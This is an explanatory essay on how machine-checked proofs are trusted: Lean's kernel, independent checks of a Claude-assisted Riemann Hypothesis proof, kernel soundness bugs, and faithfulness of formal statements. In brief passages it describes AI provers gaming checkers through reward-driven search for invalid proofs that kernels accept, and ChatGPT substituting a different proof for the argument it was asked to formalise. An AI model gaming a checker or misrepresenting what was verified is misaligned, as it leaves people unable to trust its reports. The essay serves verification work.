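Researchers cannot test this with today's strongest language models, because those models have already learned our notation and definitions. The small agent that Ota and colleagues trained on only axioms is more informative. It rediscovered proof by contradiction, but in a form that no logician would have chosen. On this evidence, a machine's formal system would probably share many theorems with ours where the two address the same questions, but its definitions and its choice of what to prove could be very different.

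## How can people check a proof that nobody can read?

So far, machines have written their formal proofs in systems that people designed, so people can have even a 17-million-line proof checked without reading it. In the 1970s, philosophers and mathematicians began arguing about whether such a check is good enough, after a computer first carried out the part of a famous proof that was too long for anyone to go through.

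### Proofs that nobody could survey

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that if the smallest map contained it, an even smaller map would also need five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five. The computer's part took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

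In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". They had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and see that it is correct. Readers of Appel and Haken could not do that. They accepted the computer's part because they believed the machine had worked properly, which is an empirical belief, like trust in a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko compared this to an imaginary community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon at first proves his theorems in the usual way, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer was any better than relying on Simon.

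Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that they have one. He saw the computer as a new way to survey proofs of the old kind. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs also depend on empirical beliefs. For example, anyone who does a long multiplication on paper trusts that they copied the digits correctly. The history of the four-colour theorem supports their point. Alfred Kempe published a short, surveyable proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake only 11 years later.

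Later computer proofs were far longer. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has a single colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Such a colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, which anyone can verify by checking a suitable example, but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, so the researchers could not try each one separately. Their program ruled out huge groups of colourings at once and recorded the proof in a file of about 200 terabytes.

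No one will read that file, but each of its steps is simple enough for a short program to check. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked the result with a program they had proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. This answers part of Tymoczko's objection, because people could survey the proof that the checker is correct, though not the proof it checked.

Georges Gonthier had done something similar for the four-colour theorem in 2005, with a complete formal proof in Coq. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* uses the gap between the theorem's first proof in 1976 and Gonthier's as an example of how far formalisation used to trail research. It also cites the objection that nobody could formalise extremely hard proofs without a ridiculous amount of work, which the QED manifesto, a 1993 proposal to formalise mathematics, tried to answer. The first proof of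 the Riemann Hypothesis was formal, so there was no gap.

Proof assistants also weaken the comparison with Simon. The Martians could only ask Simon again, but someone who distrusts a proof checker can read its code, write another one and run both on a different computer. If Claude had merely announced that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, people would have had to take its word for it, as the Martians took Simon's. Because there is a Lean proof, they can check the result regardless of who or what wrote it.

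### What the kernel does with a proof

A proof in Lean that "p and q" implies "q and p" takes two lines:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q", and gives "q and p" as the proposition to prove. The second line is the proof. And.intro is a function that takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another, and returns a proof of both together.

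The kernel works out what the second line proves and compares it with the statement:

1. By assumption, h proves p ∧ q.
2. So h.right proves q, and h.left proves p.
3. Given a proof of q and then a proof of p, And.intro returns a proof of q ∧ p.
4. The statement asks for q ∧ p, so the kernel accepts.

If someone swapped h.right and h.left, the kernel would arrive at p ∧ q instead of q ∧ p and reject the proof. Any reader would take the two to mean the same, but the kernel can't assume this because it is what the theorem is meant to prove. The kernel also has to calculate at times. To accept "both sides are the same" as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates 2 + 2 and compares the result with 4.

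Long proofs repeat the same operations many times. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can cite it by name, and the kernel only has to check that each citation fits. Freer and Subramanian write the theorem above in three styles, one of which leaves the construction to a tactic, and the kernel receives the same proof each time. They estimate that the official kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. Trusting the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof therefore mainly requires trusting those 8,000 lines, plus whatever is needed to run them and to state the theorem.

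### The Riemann proof and its statement

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library of 175,187 files. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's length as 17,374,215 lines. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the library and no comments.

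Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published a blog post with four criteria for a claim that Lean has checked a proof: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies these criteria and concludes that Alpöge's library meets all four.

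Mathlib already contained the formal statement, so Alpöge did not have to write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement and much of the theory of the zeta function. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions, and 1 is the only point where the zeta function has no value.

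According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition carefully. The definition also predated the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. This explains how the check could be so quick. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times expected that reviewing the stated theorem and looking for hidden assumptions could take weeks. That estimate would have been reasonable if Alpöge had written his own definitions.

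### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

To compile the library, Lean runs the tactics in every file and turns the code into proofs that the kernel can check. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file, a plain list of definitions and proofs without the programs that produced them. One of them was Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his check with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped to check Anthropic's proof. He published the scripts so that others could repeat the check without Claude Code.

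Compiling also means running code written by strangers. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that tactics can do anything on the user's computer, and that a malicious library could compromise the machine so thoroughly that any later check would be meaningless. So volunteers also compiled the library in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. Maier reports that this produced exactly the same export file. The communities then checked the exported proof, which contains no executable code.

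A successful build doesn't show that the library proves the right theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises checking whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. A library could also define a different function, call it the "zeta function", and prove something easy about it. To rule this out, the communities wrote a short file that states the Riemann Hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in that file.

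Volunteers added a test that does not depend on how Mathlib defines the zeta function. Robin's inequality states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. The number 5,040 itself narrowly fails, since its divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality holds for all larger numbers exactly if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Maier reports that the volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, and that the result passed a full Comparator run. Someone who doubts Mathlib's zeta function can therefore read a much more elementary statement instead.

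### Axioms and independent kernels

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Alpöge's five main theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four versions of its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Rubinstein found that they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats logically equivalent statements as equal, the second permits definitions such as defining the integers as pairs of natural numbers, and the third is the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty collection. According to Lean's reference manual, the list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because the "sorry" that authors can write in place of a missing proof appears as an additional axiom.

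Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found that Lean had two conflicting results for extracting a one-byte piece of text at an impossibly distant position. Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version of the same function returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and Lean displayed the resulting proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct.

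The kernel had worked correctly here. The proof used a feature that lets compiled code do a calculation and then adds the result as an axiom. Anyone who looked at the list of axioms would have noticed a fourth entry, but the extra axiom did not trigger an error message.

Several kernels besides Lean's own then checked the Riemann proof. These were written separately, so a bug in one would probably not occur in the others. The table combines results from Rubinstein, Maier and Head Topics. Maier and Head Topics both draw on the log that Andrew Sutherland published at MIT.

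| Kernel | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files, one at a time |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) that the five theorems depend on |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the exported proof |
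| con-ron | Rust | Accepted the exported proof |

Accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof by 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities list it among the kernels that had, but Maier writes that this run was still going on the morning of 22 November, as were the last stages of the Comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for. The difference matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted every file separately. A theorem also needs only one valid proof, and Rubinstein reports that on 26 November all five kernels and a stricter "paranoid" version of Lean's own accepted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems.

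### The Clay Institute has not decided

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication and at least two years to pass afterwards. Mathematicians must also have generally accepted the solution.

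In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to the same article, the institute will make an award only after formal verification is complete. By then, the communities had already certified both the statement and the proof, and no check had rejected either, so this condition does not imply that the proof is in doubt. The institute has yet to decide how the prize rules apply to a proof that AI helped to find and that exists mainly as code.

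Maier quotes Sutherland telling Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". The remaining risk is that something all these checks relied on is wrong.

### Bugs in the kernels

Kernels do have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two in its kernel in one week of July 2026, and either could have caused Lean to accept a false theorem.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug created no new danger. It did not affect people who used Comparator.

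The other was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Kumar's code contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a small proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

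The bug affected types whose members contain collections of other members, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. When such a type had a parameter that none of its data used, the kernel skipped part of its checking. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), an attacker could exploit this even if the user checked the proof with Comparator.

The independent kernel nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Cross-checking therefore does not guarantee that a proof is valid. If two kernels each accepted one in 1,000 invalid proofs, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one invalid proof in a million. This calculation no longer holds once somebody searches for an invalid proof that both kernels accept. Training that rewards an AI system whenever a checker accepts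 its proof amounts to such a search, even if nobody intends it, so a cross-checked proof calls for more caution if a machine found it than if an honest person did.

The developers and volunteers now look for such bugs systematically. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, many of them written to trigger a particular mistake. In late November it listed 36 checker versions, some of them variants of one another, and nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Those nine included none of the five kernels that had accepted the Riemann proof. The arena can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and Lean's own kernel had been in use for years before the July bugs were found.

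A more thorough approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean, so people can use Lean to prove theorems about its code. At that point, the project had verified only parts of the kernel, but the work had already uncovered one bug that made a false proof possible.

### Compilers and hardware

A compiler translates a kernel's source code into machine code, and the compiler can make mistakes or contain malicious code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that would secretly add a back door to the login program when compiling it. The compiler would also copy the code that did this into any new version of itself, so that nobody could find it by reading source code. The kernels that checked the Riemann proof are written in three languages and rely on different compilers, which makes a shared fault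 unlikely, though the compilers may have components in common.

Programs also depend on supporting code that manages memory and reads files. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* (2026) reports a bug in this part of Lean, found by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. If a program tried to read the largest possible number of bytes, Lean's calculation of the space needed went past the largest number it could store and wrapped around to a small one. Lean then reserved only 23 bytes for an almost unlimited amount of data. The bug is outside the kernel and does not amount to a false proof. But the excess data can overwrite other parts of a program's memory, and a kernel's verdict is unreliable if the memory that holds it has been corrupted.

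Hardware can also fail, as when a stray particle changes a bit in a computer's memory. Repeating the check is an effective defence. For an invalid proof to pass, the fault would have to occur at exactly the step where the kernel should have rejected it, and occur again for everyone who repeated the check. This is much less likely than a mistake by a human referee. Tymoczko was right that trust in a computer proof is partly empirical, but the evidence for the Riemann proof comes from many machines and several programs, while an ordinary long proof may have been checked by only two or three people.

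### Could the logic itself be faulty?

All the kernels implement the same logic, so comparing them offers no protection if that logic is inconsistent, meaning it can prove both a statement and its negation.

It would be convenient if Lean could prove its own consistency, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 excludes this. It applies to every consistent formal system that has axioms a program can recognise and is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel's argument has four steps:

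1. He constructed a sentence G which, read as a claim about the system, means "the system cannot prove G".
2. Suppose the system proved G. A program could check that proof, and since the system can do arithmetic, it could also prove that the proof exists. It would then have proved both G and the opposite of G. So if the system is consistent, it cannot prove G.
3. The system can carry out this argument itself. It can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, then G".
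4. If it could also prove "this system is consistent", it would have a proof of G, which step 2 excludes.

A system's proof of its own consistency would give little assurance, because an inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent. Any guarantee therefore has to depend on some other theory, which can't guarantee its own consistency either.

For Lean, that other theory is set theory. Logicians have proved that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, stay consistent after adding axioms for certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists regard these additional axioms as mild compared with many others they work with, and have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is strong evidence of consistency but not a proof.

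The result about ZFC applies to Lean's logic as described on paper, but a kernel is a program that may depart from that description. The checkers con-leche and con-ron are meant to close this gap. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee covers both flaws in the logic and mistakes in the checker's rules. It is valuable because in each of the July bugs, the kernel's code allowed something that the logic did not.

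The guarantee still depends on set theory being consistent and on the compiler and the computer working. Somebody also has to check the correctness proof, and if a proof assistant does that, people have to trust its kernel for this one task. The guarantee covers only the proofs that a checker accepts, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. In the arena, con-leche and con-ron each gave no verdict on nine of the 247 test proofs. For someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, failing to accept a valid proof is a safer error than accepting an invalid one.

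If Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent and the kernels applied it correctly. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number above 5,040 would break Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean could carry out that calculation, so it could prove both the inequality and an exception to it, which is impossible in a consistent logic. Consistency is not enough for every theorem, because a consistent system can prove some false statements if no finite calculation would show that they are false.

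## How do people know that the checked statement is the one they meant?

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Experts vetted the formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof of it. Most formal statements get much less attention, and surprisingly many are wrong.

### Statements that look right

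On paper, 1/0 is undefined. A function in Lean has to return something for every input of the right type, so Lean's division returns 0 when the denominator is 0. Similarly, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. Experienced users find these conventions convenient, but they change the meaning of innocent-looking statements:

```lean
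theorem reciprocal (x : ℝ) : 1 / x ≠ 0 := sorry

theorem undo (a b : ℕ) : (a - b) + b = a := sorry
```

The first statement is meant to express that no real number has a reciprocal of zero. A mathematician would agree, because nobody would think of trying x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 is a counterexample. Adding the assumption x ≠ 0 repairs the statement. The second is meant to express that subtracting b and adding it back changes nothing. But with a = 2 and b = 3, Lean calculates (2 − 3) + 3 = 0 + 3 = 3, not 2. Using integers instead of natural numbers repairs this statement.

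Nobody can prove either statement as it stands, so a failed attempt may reveal the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without revealing them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The problem concerned the shortest period of a sequence, and an early Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a smaller period. No sequence could satisfy the assumptions, so any conclusion followed from them.

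Lean can also accept a file that contains a typo. If a translator misspells a variable, Lean may, under its default settings, treat the misspelling as a new variable.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand, over ten months, for the main results of 50 papers in that journal, one of the top in mathematics. They reviewed every statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for remaining errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). The team had mostly chosen papers whose results were easy to state in Lean, so the rate could well be higher for harder material.

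In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false because the paper left out an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a positive number, and the bound has log ℓ as a factor. When ℓ is 1, the bound is 0, so it fails. Readers would have assumed that ℓ was at least 2.

The Formal Conjectures repository, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors, contains thousands of open and solved problems in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports an audit of 100 of its statements, which found at least 14 that did not keep the meaning of the original. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could have received unearned credit on about 3% of the audited statements. The paper counts 291 corrected statements in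 the whole repository, while Browning and colleagues count 511 merged corrections by early October 2026, so the two presumably count differently.

Errors also distort the test scores of AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and got 4,833 warnings, including 398 defects that they could prove. These numbers do not give an error rate, because the checks covered several versions of the same sets and many warnings were harmless. Half of the proven defects came from files in one set, ProverBench. Those files introduced axioms, which a prover can cite instead of proving anything.

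To measure the effect on scores, they corrected 20 statements that had been unprovable. Two provers had solved none of the originals; one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another set, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a total score, so a plausible total is no evidence that the statements are correct.

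### An Erdős problem solved in its easier form

A formal statement can match its source exactly and still differ from what the author meant. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of several chosen bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. When 1 is subtracted from each base, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

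The problem is easy if 1 is allowed as the zeroth power of each base. The available powers, in order of size, are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The three 1s make every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends the range to 6, the 4 extends it to 10, and the 7 extends it to 17. No gap appears as long as each new power is at most one more than the total of the earlier ones, and the condition on the bases guarantees this. The harder version leaves out the 1s, or any fixed number of the smallest powers. Without the 1s, the sums miss 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 at the start, and a proof has to show that such gaps eventually stop.

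Harmonic's AI Aristotle solved the easier of two versions of Erdős Problem 124. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Bloom explains that Erdős and three co-authors asked the harder question in 1996, and that Erdős alone asked the easier one in two obscure collections in 1997. Bloom accepts the proof as a correct solution to a problem Erdős posed, but speculates that Erdős may have miswritten the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found its solution within hours.

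The problem was easy because of its English wording, so a perfect translation into Lean would not have made it harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a mistranslation. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Problem 728 had a better outcome, although its wording was vague when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle in January 2026. Forum participants then agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the intended problem as fully solved.

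Experts therefore check more than whether such solutions are valid. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". The others were wrong or were correct only in a sense that missed the point of the problem.

### Ways to check a statement

The obvious method is to have an expert read the statement and every definition it uses. Formal Conjectures requires a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. When Browning and colleagues were unsure what a paper meant, they asked its authors.

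But reviewers overlook things, as the 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements show, and they can misjudge which omissions matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear-algebra exercise as an error because its Lean version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the result requires. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's.

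A second method is to prove things that should follow from a definition. Someone who defines "prime" can check that 2 and 3 satisfy the definition and that 1 and 4 do not. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are such tests or basic properties of definitions. Its maintainers also run automatic provers on the open problems, trying to prove and to disprove each one. A surprisingly easy success usually means that the statement is wrong. The *Annals* statements have done well in similar tests. By 2 October, AI provers had proved 40 of the 50, and nobody had found another mistake in them since their release.

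People can also write the statement in a second way and prove that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose one version defines a prime as "a number with exactly two divisors" and the other as "a number that is not a product of two numbers unless one of them is 1". The second definition wrongly includes 1, so the proof of equivalence will fail for that number and expose the mistake. If the proof succeeds, both versions are right unless they share the same error. This is why it was useful that volunteers derived Robin's inequality from the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Formulations that mathematicians treat as interchangeable may still need a long proof of equivalence in Lean.

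Language models can help find suspicious statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems where people had already identified the errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were justified. Browning and colleagues used newer models, which found real errors in experts' work. A person still has to decide whether each alarm is right.

Finally, someone who has not seen the original can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that others can compare the translation with the original. This catches a missing assumption or a wrong quantity. It is less likely to catch errors caused by Lean's special conventions, because a translator will naturally write "a minus b" for `a - b` and so restore the meaning that the Lean version had lost. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) object more generally in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that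 the translation back must also be faithful, which raises the same difficulty again. The method therefore cannot guarantee that the Lean statement is the intended one, but any mismatch it reveals is still worth investigating.

### Two kinds of autoformalisation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen focus mainly on proofs. They point out that people use "autoformalisation", the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, for two quite different tasks.

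When a theorem is already stated correctly in Lean, an AI can use a written proof as a guide and revise its code until Lean accepts it. Lean's acceptance is enough for that task, but it cannot establish that an AI has faithfully translated a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments.

Their simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a "proof" that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The second assertion is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

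They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof instead. That proof uses the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Lean accepted the proof, so the theorem is true, but the user's argument is still wrong. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think it had verified the user's argument.

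The same thing can happen to a correct argument. In another example, they gave ChatGPT a valid proof about symmetric matrices that begins by changing the coordinates. The Lean version skipped that step and calculated directly with the original matrix. Lean can't detect the change because it never compares its input with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

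At least one attempt to translate whole texts faithfully has gone badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks, producing 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote responses from the Lean community's forum. Jack McCarthy examined the 56% of target statements that Meta claimed to have formalised in one of the books, and could not find one that was accurate. Brian Nugent wrote that in algebraic geometry the project had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. These comments cover only parts of the project and don't give an overall error rate, but finding no accurate statements in a book is far worse than any result in the audits of human-reviewed statements.

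### Where the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differ

OpenAI published two versions of its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, one in Lean and one as a conventional paper. The paper is 166 pages long, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026). OpenAI describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results, but Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where they do not match.

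One of these is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns an operation N, which takes the derivative of a function F in a fixed direction, and the inverse operation N⁻¹, which undoes it. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. For some constants C and K that do not depend on F, the two versions are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

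To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean code needs five. The paper's number comes from a short calculation:

1. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the height of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Applying N⁻¹ can multiply that height by up to a constant times |k|.
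3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to a constant times |k|ᵐ.
4. The total is at most a constant times 1/|k|³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r · 1/r³ = 1/r², and adding this up over all r gives a finite number.

The Lean proof uses a sum with 1/|k|⁴ instead of 1/|k|³, which requires one more derivative. Its estimate is also correct, but weaker than the paper's. This mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, because the function F in this lemma is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches its final theorem with five. The calculation above supports the paper's figure of four, but Lean did not verify that line of the paper.

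The other, deeper mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure at a large distance, which is part of a proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound uses only the size of the difference between the two velocities, but the Lean bound also includes how steeply that difference varies. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a more easily proved version of that theorem and a different inequality.

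Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to help look for discrepancies and then examined these two by hand, a process they call delicate and highly time-consuming. Two examples do not show how much of the paper the Lean code leaves unverified. The group also predicts, from only a preliminary look, that the formalisation of OpenAI's result on the related Euler equations is very likely to contain substantial mismatches.

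They explicitly make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The main statement is also not in dispute. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the version already in that repository, changing only notation and technical details.

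OpenAI replied, according to Hindustan Times, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatches, but it would also support the critics' main point, because Lean would have checked only one of the proofs and people would still have to referee the other.

A Lean check gives readers some confidence in the written argument, so the critics go too far in suggesting that it may offer "no confidence". Knowing that a theorem is true rules out one possible error in the paper, a false conclusion. Lean has also checked the paper's reasoning wherever the code follows it, but readers cannot tell where that is until somebody compares the code with the paper.

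### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust automatic translation. They argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

They imagine a textbook that starts with a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and variables n, x₁, x₂ and so on. It defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, x₂, …. It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

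The remark is trivial if r exists, but r may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no such N. A careless translation can hide this, because Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the original remark refers to a number that does not exist.

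A translator that always avoided such mistranslations would have to decide, for every polynomial, whether N exists. To confirm even one candidate for N, it must establish that a search for solutions would never succeed, which is as hard as the halting problem. A device that solved the halting problem could test the candidates one at a time, but if none worked it would go on testing forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with at least nine variables besides n, no method works for every polynomial, even with such a device. By building more layers of "for every" and "there exists" into the definition, they obtain problems at every level of an infinite scale of difficulty. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

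The conclusion depends on requiring a translator to handle every text in an infinite family, to always either translate or refuse, and to refuse whenever a text refers to something that does not exist.

The last requirement is debatable. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present King of France is bald" is false if France has no king, because the sentence partly claims that there is one. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence is neither true nor false. On Russell's view, a translator can always write "N exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1" in Lean, and this translation is faithful whether or not N exists. Proving it is a separate task. Mathematicians separate translation from proof in the same way when they formalise an open conjecture. The theorem depends on a view closer to Strawson's.

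The requirement to always give an answer is also stricter than what people expect of human translators, who can say they are unsure or ask the author. People following a fixed procedure could not meet it either, so the theorem does not show that machines translate worse than people.

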